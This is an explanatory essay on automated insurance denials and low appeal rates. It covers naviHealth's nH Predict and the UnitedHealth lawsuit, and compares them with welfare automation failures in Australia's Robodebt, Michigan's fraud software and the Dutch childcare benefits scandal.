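Horný's team found no link between education and contesting a denial. Schooling may matter less than people assume, or billing offices may file most of the challenges. If they do, the patient's education would have little effect even if it mattered a great deal to patients who appeal on their own.

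The strongest evidence that help itself matters comes from Deshpande and Li's study of Social Security office closings. The closings removed help with applications without directly changing anyone's income, health or schooling, and benefit awards still fell. The offices were open to anyone, so the study measures the value of assistance rather than personal connections. Slightly longer journeys and waits may also have caused some of the fall.

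## Do decision-makers gain when few people appeal?

An insurer saves money on a denial only if the denial stands, so it usually gains when people don't appeal. Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed amount per member, and money the insurer doesn't spend on care can become profit.

Let *V* be what the refused care would have cost the insurer, *a* the probability that someone appeals, *r* the probability that an appeal reverses the denial, and *k* the insurer's cost of handling an appeal. The expected saving from a denial is

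*V*(1 − *ar*) − *ak*.

Traditional Medicare pays an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay. At the June 2024 appeal rate of 18 percent and overturn rate of 95 percent, an insurer that denies such a stay can expect to save 16,000 × (1 − 0.18 × 0.95), or about $13,260, before handling costs. Those costs hardly matter, because the average denial would lose money only if each appeal cost the insurer more than about $74,000.

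Losing appeals also costs little when few people file them. An insurer that reversed every appealed denial would still save $13,120 per denial, $144 less than if it reversed 95 percent of them. If everyone appealed and 95 percent won, it would save $800 per denial and lose money if handling an appeal cost more than that. The table leaves out handling costs and assumes a 95 percent overturn rate throughout. Its last column also assumes, for illustration, that the insurer spends $5,000 on other care for each patient whose denial stands.

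| Share of denials appealed | Expected saving per denial | With $5,000 of substitute care |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $16,000 | $11,000 |
| 18% | $13,260 | $9,120 |
| 50% | $8,400 | $5,780 |
| 100% | $800 | $550 |

The formula treats correct and wrongful denials alike, but saving money on a nursing stay the patient did not need is what cost control is supposed to achieve. The $16,000 is probably also too high. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites research finding that Medicare Advantage plans pay nursing facilities less than traditional Medicare does.

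### Substitute care, quality ratings and lawsuits

A patient who is denied a stay in a nursing facility may need nurses and therapists to visit her at home, or may end up back in hospital. Requests to UnitedHealthcare for home health care more than quadrupled in the first full year that naviHealth managed its members' care after hospital stays. The company told the subcommittee that it had begun requiring authorization for more home care and that patients had come to prefer recovering at home. The data don't show how many of these patients the company had first denied a stay in a nursing facility.

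A health plan can protect its quality rating by reversing the denials that people appeal, and it still keeps the money it saves on the denials that nobody appeals. Quality ratings therefore reduce the plan's savings less than one might expect.

Lawsuits could deter wrongful denials that nobody appeals. But if an insurer saves an average of $9,120 per denial and one denial in a hundred leads to a successful lawsuit, each of those lawsuits would have to cost the insurer about $912,000 to cancel the savings. Patients also have trouble suing, partly because Medicare law generally requires them to finish their appeals first. Insurers may worry more about their reputations, since members can change plans. But healthy members may not learn how their plan treats people who need a nursing home.

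### Cheaper denials, but not cheaper appeals

Issuing a denial also costs money, mainly for the reviewer's time. That cost is trivial compared with a $16,000 stay, so insurers had reason to refuse expensive care long before they had software. Automation reduces the time reviewers spend on each denial, which can make refusing cheap care worthwhile too.

Suppose an insurer considers refusing to pay for a $40 lab test. Five percent of patients appeal, 80 percent of them win, and each appeal costs $100 to handle. Refusing saves the insurer an average of $33.40, before the cost of reviewing the claim. If a doctor paid $150 an hour spends 15 minutes on the claim, the review costs $37.50 and the insurer loses money. If software finds the claim and the doctor signs the refusal in seconds, the insurer keeps nearly the whole $33.40.

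Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was one for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment, and company doctors could then reject the mismatches in batches. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in a joint investigation for The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, found that Cigna's doctors used it to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna had estimated that 5 percent of people would appeal. The rejections could leave patients with a bill, although Cigna said the system sped up payment and, because it ran after treatment, did not deny anyone care.

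The Senate subcommittee's documents describe similar time savings at other insurers. UnitedHealthcare found that software pointing reviewers to evidence in a patient's file cut six to ten minutes from each review. CVS managers expected the division that ran Medicare Advantage to receive 16 percent more requests for procedures in 2019, with 9 percent fewer people to review them, or about 28 percent more requests per reviewer.

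When UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff, requests were handled faster and the denial rate rose, according to the minutes of an internal committee. Faster review doesn't necessarily lead to more denials. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence against the requests that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the model may have made decisions more accurate. But the denial rate would also have risen if the tool highlighted reasons to refuse more often than reasons to approve, and the minutes don't rule that out.

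Judging by CVS's estimates, an insurer can save much more by refusing care than by reducing labor. In October 2022, the company estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It attributed $2.5 billion in medical savings to 225,000 denials of such admissions, or about $11,100 each. Both estimates cover all of its insurance business, not just Medicare Advantage.

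Neither kind of automation makes an appeal easier for the patient. Mrs. Kemp still has to understand the notice, get her records and persuade a busy doctor to write a letter. Software could help her draft the appeal, but only after she has decided that the refusal is worth fighting.

### Why appeals can look efficient and miss most errors

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) makes a good economic argument for relying on appeals. People who lose a case often know things about the decision that officials do not, including that it was wrong. If wronged people appeal and others don't, reviewers can concentrate on the cases likely to contain errors, which may cost less than making every first decision more carefully. The argument also explains why the person who lost starts the appeal, rather than the higher authority.

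Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 200 of them wrong, and an outside reviewer can judge any case correctly for $100. If all 200 wronged patients appeal and nobody else does, the reviewer corrects every error for $20,000. Reviewing all 1,000 denials would correct the same errors but cost $100,000.

For this to work, appealing must be worthwhile only for people who were wronged. As with the ordeals that Nichols and Zeckhauser described, that assumption fails when the burden depends on a patient's health, money or help at home rather than on the merits of her case. *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* points out that Shavell treats appeals as coming only from people with legitimate cases. In health insurance, the bigger problem seems to be people with legitimate cases who don't appeal.

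If 160 of the 200 wronged patients are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, the reviewer corrects 40 errors for $4,000. Each correction still costs $100, so the process looks as efficient as before, although four-fifths of the errors remain. Finding them would require checking the other 960 denials, at a cost of $600 per error. Making appeals easier for everyone might not help much, because healthy people with weak cases could start appealing before very ill people with strong ones.

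Appeals might also prevent errors, even if few people file them. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of an appeal leads decision-makers to decide better, and that they can prevent appeals by anticipating which decisions people would challenge. This works if a reversal harms the decision-maker. A judge's reputation may suffer when a higher court reverses her, but an insurer that reverses its own denial mostly just pays for care it already owed.

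The threat also protects patients unequally if insurers can predict who will appeal. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to flag denials of post-hospital care that patients were likely to appeal. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, their stated aim was to make the correct decision early and so avoid appeals and reversals. That could benefit patients, since an insurer that studies its reversed denials may learn not to repeat its mistakes.

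But the expected saving depends heavily on how likely the patient is to appeal. With the same $16,000 stay and 95 percent overturn rate, denying a patient who is 90 percent likely to appeal saves $2,320 on average, while denying one who is 2 percent likely to appeal saves about $15,700. An insurer that took extra care only with patients likely to appeal would have fewer denials overturned and could still wrongly deny everyone else. The emails record only a proposal, not a working system.

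### Studies of rationing by hassle

The formula covers only people who receive a denial. Paperwork can also save an insurer money by discouraging doctors from making a request at all.

Brot-Goldberg, Burn and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, a study of Medicare drug plans. The plans differ in which drugs require prior authorization. Medicare assigns some low-income members to default plans at random, so those assigned to stricter plans are unlikely to be healthier than the others. Requiring authorization for a drug reduced its use by 26.8 percent. About half of the people who went without the drug took a related one instead, and the other half took neither.

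The authorization restrictions cut drug spending by about $96 per member per year and added about $10 in paperwork costs. The researchers also estimate that the savings probably exceeded what patients would have been willing to pay for the drugs they went without. This is a serious argument for authorization. But willingness to pay is a poor guide to medical need among people with little money. Also, when a doctor prescribes something else to avoid the form, there is no denial to appeal.

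In *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024) tracked how doctors billed different insurers, received denials and resubmitted claims. Doctors lost about 18 percent of their Medicaid revenue to unpaid bills and the cost of pursuing payment, compared with about 5 percent for Medicare and 2 to 3 percent for commercial insurance.

The researchers then looked at doctors who moved between states and at practices that operated in more than one. Doctors were less willing to take Medicaid patients where billing was more difficult, and this difficulty affected their willingness about as much as Medicaid's payment rates did. A patient can therefore lose access to a doctor because other patients' claims were denied. The study doesn't show that anyone made billing difficult on purpose, and driving doctors away also harms the program.

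### How nH Predict forecasts a stay

The best-known dispute over automated denials concerns nH Predict, the program that naviHealth uses to forecast a patient's recovery. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news outlet STAT, explain that it uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of 6 million past patients. It then estimates from their records how long the patient will need care and when she can leave.

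Even an accurate forecast can be a bad cutoff for coverage. If the forecast is the median stay of similar patients, ending everyone's coverage on that day would be too early for about half of them, unless a reviewer examined each patient and departed from the forecast when necessary.

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was forecast to need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, even though her notes showed that she couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the forecast while arguing that she no longer qualified for coverage. More than a year later, a judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her for more than three weeks of care. By then she had spent her savings and enrolled in Medicaid.

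Staff may also have had reasons to stick to the forecast. STAT's *Denied by AI* reports that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and that employees could be fired if they did not follow the projections closely. For a single 16-day stay, 1 percent is less than four hours. If the target applied to the average, one patient could stay longer if another left early, but a manager would still have had a reason to resist long stays.

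naviHealth says its forecasts don't decide coverage. Its spokesman told KFF Health News, for *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only" and help patients and facilities plan for discharge. The same article notes that the company's website advertised savings for health plans. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth originally offered insurers a share of whatever it saved by managing their members' care after they left hospital. UnitedHealth bought the company in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion.

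### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

In November 2023, the estates of two Medicare Advantage members, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), UnitedHealth ended his nursing coverage after two and a half weeks of physical therapy, although the therapist's notes still recorded weakness and limited movement. His family appealed and lost.

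The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, knowing that 90 percent of its denials were wrong and that only about 0.2 percent of members would appeal. Neither number is well supported. The complaint gives no source for its claim that appeals succeed over 90 percent of the time. It also treats that share as the error rate for all of the program's denials, though the ones people appeal may differ from the rest. The 0.2 percent comes from a KFF study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. In Medicare Advantage, people appeal 18 percent of skilled nursing denials, which is 90 times that rate.

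Even with an 18 percent appeal rate, an insurer keeps most of the savings from its denials, so the argument doesn't depend on those numbers. The plaintiffs still have to prove that UnitedHealth let the forecast replace its doctors' judgment. *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed by five plaintiffs in a separate case against Humana, makes similar allegations about the same program.

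### Must patients finish their appeals before they can sue?

Patients with a claim under Medicare law must normally complete every level of the appeals process before a federal court will hear it, a requirement known as exhaustion. This gives insurers and agencies a chance to correct their own mistakes, but someone who can't manage the appeals usually can't sue either.

None of the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case had completed the appeals process. UnitedHealth argued in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that they could not avoid it by alleging that further appeals would be futile or that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

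Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota mostly disagreed in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). He found that the requirement applied, because the plaintiffs were ultimately complaining about refused benefits, but he waived it. Some patients had allegedly gone without care and become sicker or died, and later payment could not undo that. He also relied on allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the last stages, so that no patient ever received the final decision needed to go to court.

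At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that UnitedHealth did either thing. The company still reserved its exhaustion argument in the *Joint Status Report* (2025). If the allegations are true, UnitedHealth could lose almost every appeal and still keep a judge from reviewing its methods, while paying only a few claims.

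The ruling also dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims under state law because federal Medicare law overrides them, leaving breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The main question now is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage. Either side could therefore win without a finding on how many patients needed more care.

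### What UnitedHealth must disclose

The plaintiffs then asked for internal records, and UnitedHealth objected to many of the requests. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota decided the dispute in March 2026 (*Order*, 2026).

She ordered the company to hand over its policies for nursing facility claims since 2017, its documents analyzing nH Predict, and records of the designers' goals for the program. It also had to produce documents about the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and the evaluations, pay and disciplinary records of staff who make recommendations about this care. Finally, it had to identify the doctors and coordinators who handled coverage terminations for 300 other members, so that the plaintiffs could look beyond their own cases.

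UnitedHealth did not have to provide the program's source code, rules or data. The plaintiffs may therefore learn how managers expected staff to use the forecasts without being able to rerun the program to test its accuracy. When Ross and Herman investigated the program, naviHealth had published no scientific study of how well it worked in practice.

The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action on behalf of other members. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request this and set December 2027 as the date to be ready for trial. Those dates may have slipped, because in September the court gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and told both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

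The same entry allowed UnitedHealth to add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, as it had requested in *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The doctrine generally prevents people from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) disputes its use here. The plaintiffs say they paid premiums for a human review they did not get. Even if they win on this claim, they may recover part of their premiums rather than the value of the care they missed.

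### Do naviHealth's reversed denials support the allegations?

Federal data appear to support the complaint. HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14 percent of the skilled nursing requests it processed in June 2024, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. When patients or providers appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97 percent of them, compared with the 90 percent in the complaint.

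But these denials may not have involved nH Predict. They concern admission to a nursing facility, while Lokken's case, like much of the dispute, concerns when coverage ends for a patient already there. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth says that naviHealth's care coordinators have not used the program in any part of admission reviews since May 2023, more than a year before the inspector general's sample. LeadingAge says naviHealth does use an algorithm for these requests. The inspector general's figures can't resolve this disagreement because they don't show which software reviewers used.

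naviHealth also refuses many requests in areas where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. It denied 73 percent of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68 percent of those for inpatient rehabilitation, both higher than the rates for insurers' own staff and other contractors, as Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Whatever explains those denials, it is apparently not this program. Human reviewers working under strict rules or pressure to save money could produce the same pattern.

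UnitedHealth refused 1.4 percent of skilled nursing requests in 2019 and 12.6 percent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove much, because many other things changed in those years, including temporary pandemic rules and UnitedHealthcare's other automation projects. According to a naviHealth presentation from January 2022, a coordinator completed nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the program decided on admissions.

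Appeals against the end of a nursing stay would be a better test. But Acentra's figures on them cover all Medicare Advantage plans, and nobody has published a comparison of stays that ended close to the forecast with those that did not.

### The insurers' case

UnitedHealth Group says that only physicians refuse care on medical grounds, and that they assess each patient under Medicare's rules without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They use nH Predict's forecast to prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. This can help a patient like Mrs. Kemp.

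The company also says that coordinators use the forecast to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care. Coverage can end after such a review, so a forecast that moves the review a week earlier can lead to an earlier denial even if the physician never sees the forecast. An early review alone doesn't prove that the program caused a wrongful denial, because the physician may still be right to end the coverage.

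Insurers have good reason to review these stays. Ross and Herman, whose reporting is highly critical of naviHealth, write that nursing homes profited for decades by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed for care that patients did not need or never received. Nursing homes therefore have a financial interest in the length of a stay, just as insurers do. UnitedHealth points out that Congress wanted Medicare Advantage plans to control costs and that CMS expects them to prevent inappropriate care. The drug study by Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suggests that authorization can save much more than it costs to run.

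An incentive also doesn't prove intent. The formula gives the same saving whether an insurer denies only unnecessary care or hopes sick people will give up. Better evidence would be instructions to follow a forecast even when the medical record contradicted it, punishment for staff who approved justified stays, or a decision to keep a rule after learning that it produced wrongful denials. Some of the records that UnitedHealth must hand over could contain such evidence or support the company's account.

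However, an insurer can profit from wrongful denials without intending to. If it studies only the denials that people appeal, it can correct the mistakes it finds there in good faith and never learn about the others. When it denies a nursing stay and the patient goes home, its accounts show the same saving whether the patient did not need the stay or needed it but could not manage an appeal.

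## What happened when welfare agencies automated decisions and left errors to appeals?

Nobody knows how many unappealed health insurance denials are wrong. More is known about errors in some welfare systems, because the agency eventually had to revisit the cases of people who had never complained. This happened, to differing degrees, with Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's unemployment fraud software, Dutch childcare benefits and home care in Arkansas.

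Most of these systems were simple. Robodebt relied on a division sum, and the Michigan and Arkansas programs seem to have applied fixed rules. The Dutch tax office did use machine learning to score applications for risk, but it used the scores only to choose which files staff would check. Most of the damage there came from a rule made by officials and judges.

### Robodebt: how averaging created debts

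Australia calculates income support by the fortnight and reduces the benefit for any fortnight in which a person earns more than a set amount. The Department of Human Services had long compared the incomes people declared with the annual totals their employers gave the tax office. When the two didn't match, an officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year.

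Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, removed most of that work. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview. If a recipient did not reply to the department's letter, or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread the earnings evenly over the period the employer gave, often the whole year. If the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system raised a debt and added a 10 percent penalty.

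Suppose that Liam, an invented recipient, is unemployed for the first 13 fortnights of the year and correctly reports that he earns nothing. He then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the other 13 fortnights. His employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the system divides by 26:

$26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight.

Liam now appears to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefit. Suppose also that the rules let him earn $100 a fortnight freely and take away 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. (The real rates were different.) The system concludes that the department overpaid him by

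13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $5,850,

or $6,435 with the penalty. In fact he owes nothing.

Every figure in Liam's file is correct, including his employer's. If he recognized the annual total on the screen as right and confirmed it, the system would use his answer to raise the debt. The department did not warn people that confirming a correct total could have this result.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, officers occasionally used it, usually with the recipient's agreement. It can also err in the recipient's favor. Under the same invented rules, a person who earns nothing in one fortnight and $200 in the next should lose $50 of benefit, but the average of $100 would not show this. In 2014 the department compared averaged debts with amounts officers had worked out by hand, and just over 95 percent differed, according to the Attorney-General's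 Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The summary does not give the size of the differences or the number of debts that were too high.

### What recipients had to do, and how many did it

Under the old reviews, officers had to gather evidence that a debt existed, but Robodebt required recipients to prove that it did not. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits.

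The department deliberately left the responsible division's phone number out of its letters so that people would have to reply online. About 60 percent of the recipients in the 2015 pilots did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them. Some had moved, or had stopped checking an online account they no longer needed. When people did not respond, the system averaged their income, and some first heard of the debt from a collector.

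By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By January 27, 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

About 80 percent of the letters from the second half of 2016 ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20 percent the scheme's error rate. The department objected, and it had a point, because a letter asking someone to explain a mismatch isn't yet a mistake. But 20 percent was probably far too low an estimate of wrong debts, because it meant counting every debt raised against someone who didn't reply as correct.

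Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed federal decisions. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so a recipient first had to work out that the department had averaged her income. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that, by the commission's count, in 431 cases the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate, and in 114 it accepted averaging. Shorten, the minister responsible for government services when the commission reported, gives 424 instead of 431 in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

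The government later refunded about 381,000 people, or roughly 700 for every tribunal ruling on averaging. Recipients won about 80 percent of these rulings, similar to the overturn rate in Medicare Advantage, but that was only about one win for every thousand people refunded. The comparison is rough because some people persuaded the department to drop a debt before they reached the tribunal, and the 381,000 excludes people who had paid none of their averaged debt.

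### Rulings that changed one case at a time

When a recipient won, the department recalculated that person's debt as the tribunal directed and kept averaging everyone else's income. In 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor on the tribunal, found averaging unlawful. The department did not appeal his rulings or similar ones that followed.

The department should have either acted on the tribunal's decisions or challenged them. The law required the government to take relevant tribunal decisions into account when applying policy. If the department thought a decision was wrong, it could go to a higher level of the tribunal, and its own procedures told it to refer important legal disputes to the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not find and cite them. The New Daily's *Official never read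 key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she never read a 2017 finding that Robodebts were unenforceable.

Losing these cases cost the department little compared with the $746 million it collected and later had to return. The average refund was about $1,960, so if the 431 debts were of similar size, losing all of them cost about $840,000. Appealing a loss, however, could have produced a ruling that was much harder to ignore.

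A recipient named Masterton took the department to the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers had advised that averaging could not establish her debt. Hoping to end the case without defending the method, the department recalculated her debt using other evidence and arrived at zero. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that the company also paid the few claims that reached the last stages of appeal.

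Complaints to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, did not stop the scheme either. During an inquiry in early 2017, officials at the two departments gave the Ombudsman a false explanation of why legal advice from 2014 had warned against averaging. The Ombudsman's report that April criticized the online system but found that the debts it raised were accurate, given the information available. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal.

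### What stopped Robodebt, and who got money back

Masterton's case led the department to ask the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for an opinion. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's income had been steady. The government then settled a second case, brought by a recipient named Amato, and agreed to a court declaration to the same effect. Victoria Legal Aid, which is publicly funded, represented both women. On November 19, 2019, about three years after the tribunal's first rulings against averaging, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on tax data alone.

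Recipients began a class action that same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of it, and the government then promised to refund everyone who had paid a debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It returned $746 million and canceled another $1.751 billion in debts. People qualified whether or not they had complained or known that their debt was wrong. The government could reach everyone because the debts shared a single flaw, which the department could find in its own records.

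Compensation for the harm reached fewer people than refunds did. The class action first settled for $112 million in November 2020, and its lawyers reopened the agreement after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. In June 2026 a judge approved a further $548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of it, an average of $3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is about a third of the number who got refunds. Some of the others may not have qualified or may have suffered little, but people also had to register for this money, which they did not have to do for refunds.

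The company that financed the lawsuit has since appealed over its own share (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to protect what the claimants receive (OPAX, 2026, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*). The payments will be exempt from tax and from the income tests for benefits (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Otherwise, compensation for a false debt might have reduced a person's benefits.

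The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. SBS News puts the scheme's final cost at more than $2.4 billion. Refunds and the two settlements total about $1.4 billion, so the $2.4 billion presumably includes debts the government wrote off.

The commission also referred people for investigation in a sealed chapter of its report, though a referral does not establish wrongdoing. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, reports that the chapter came out in 2026 and names five officials and former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began.

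The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that agencies track important tribunal rulings and that the tribunal's replacement publish them. The new tribunal opened in October 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*. The commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for such a law in March 2026 in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

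### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Under Robodebt, people were accused of owing money. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further and used a program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to decide automatically that people had committed fraud. A mismatch between two records may show that a payment was wrong, but it can't show that the claimant lied, because an employer may have entered the wrong dates or the claimant may have misread the form.

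Claimants had to appeal to clear their names, and some say they never had a fair chance to do so. Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued on behalf of everyone in their position. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) sets out their allegations that the agency relied on MiDAS, violated their right to due process, and unlawfully took their tax refunds and wages without proper notice or a hearing.

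People can easily miss notices about old claims, because those who have found a job may have moved or stopped reading messages from the benefits agency. Notices that do arrive can contain too little information. Lillian Scott argued at the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023) that the wording of two of the agency's decisions had not given her adequate notice, and that this was a good reason to allow her late appeal. The judges disagreed with each other about her case. Her case may not have involved MiDAS, but an unclear notice would cause the same problem for someone the program had accused.

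There seems to be no official figure for how many of the people accused of fraud appealed, so we can't say what share of the errors appeals caught. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later began reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases decided between 2013 and 2015, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It had reversed 47.5 percent of the cases it reviewed in 2017 up to early May. If that rate held for the rest, about 13,300 of the findings were wrong.

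News reports often give a much higher error rate of 93 percent. That figure comes from an earlier review of cases the computer had decided without human involvement, so it doesn't conflict with the lower one. Even by the lower figure, nearly half of the findings proved wrong on review.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit brought by claimants, and the settlement included its newer practices (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017)). A reversed fraud finding could clear a person's name, but it did not compensate them for a lost home or ruined credit.

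The Bauserman case was about that further harm. In July 2022, nearly seven years after the automatic findings stopped, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people can usually sue the state for money when its officers violate their rights under the state constitution, as the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains. That fall, the legislature set aside $20 million for a settlement, according to MIRS News' *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022). The ruling also applies to people harmed by other state agencies, so its effect has outlasted MiDAS.

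### The Dutch parents who appealed and lost

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefits in advance and checks later whether parents were entitled to them. It used a risk-scoring model to pick some applications for closer checks. When it suspected a childcare agency of fraud, it also investigated whole groups of parents who used that agency, so families could come under suspicion even if no computer had singled them out.

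Once staff opened a file, they applied a rule that became known as "all or nothing." Parents who could not account for even a small part of their advance had to repay all of it, according to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*. For example, a family that received €9,000 and could not account for €75 would have to repay the full €9,000, rather than the €75 it would owe under a proportionate rule.

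DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Some lost their homes, and social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. Children are removed for many reasons, so the figure doesn't show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

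Parents could object to the tax office and then go to court, but they often did not know what they had supposedly done wrong. The Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English* describes the information from the tax office as very limited. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented some of the parents, said the office broke the law by withholding documents (DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021)). It is unclear how many parents objected.

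Parents who overcame these obstacles could still lose, because for years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing rule. The court checked whether the tax office had followed the rule, so a parent who admitted that €75 was missing could prove everything else and still owe €9,000. Critics argued that the law had never required full repayment and that judges had been free to reject the rule.

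A low overturn rate may mean that an agency's decisions are accurate, or that the appeal body shares the agency's mistake, as in the Dutch case. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each parent who lost an appeal would have made the tax office look more reliable. Better notices and free lawyers would have brought more parents to court, but the judges would have applied the same rule to them.

This changed only after pressure from outside the appeals system. The National Ombudsman criticized the tax office in 2017, and lawyers, journalists and members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the strict rule. A parliamentary inquiry followed in 2020 with the Dutch House of Representatives' report *Unprecedented injustice*, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year the Council of State (Raad van State) examined its own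 rulings in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). It concluded that it had kept to the strict rule for too long and apologized to the parents.

Parents are still waiting for compensation. In September 2026 the government told parliament in a letter that it had completed nearly all of its full assessments of individual parents' cases (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026). Claims for additional losses, such as damage to a parent's health, are moving much more slowly. A foundation that handles most of these claims completes about 300 a month, but it needs to complete at least 675 for the government to meet its target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027 (Dagblad010, *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in*, 2026). By October the government expected to miss the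 target, and each year of delay would cost about €200 million (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026).

Parents can claim through a government website or through the foundation. On the website, they list the losses they think they can claim for, and they may get an offer within a month. At the foundation, they tell their story and the staff work out the amount, which takes about three times as long. Four in five parents choose the foundation, perhaps because they distrust the government after what happened, or because they would rather wait longer than work out a legal claim by themselves. If the second reason is common, a fast procedure that leaves the work to the claimant may help fewer people than its designers expect.

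### Home care hours in Arkansas

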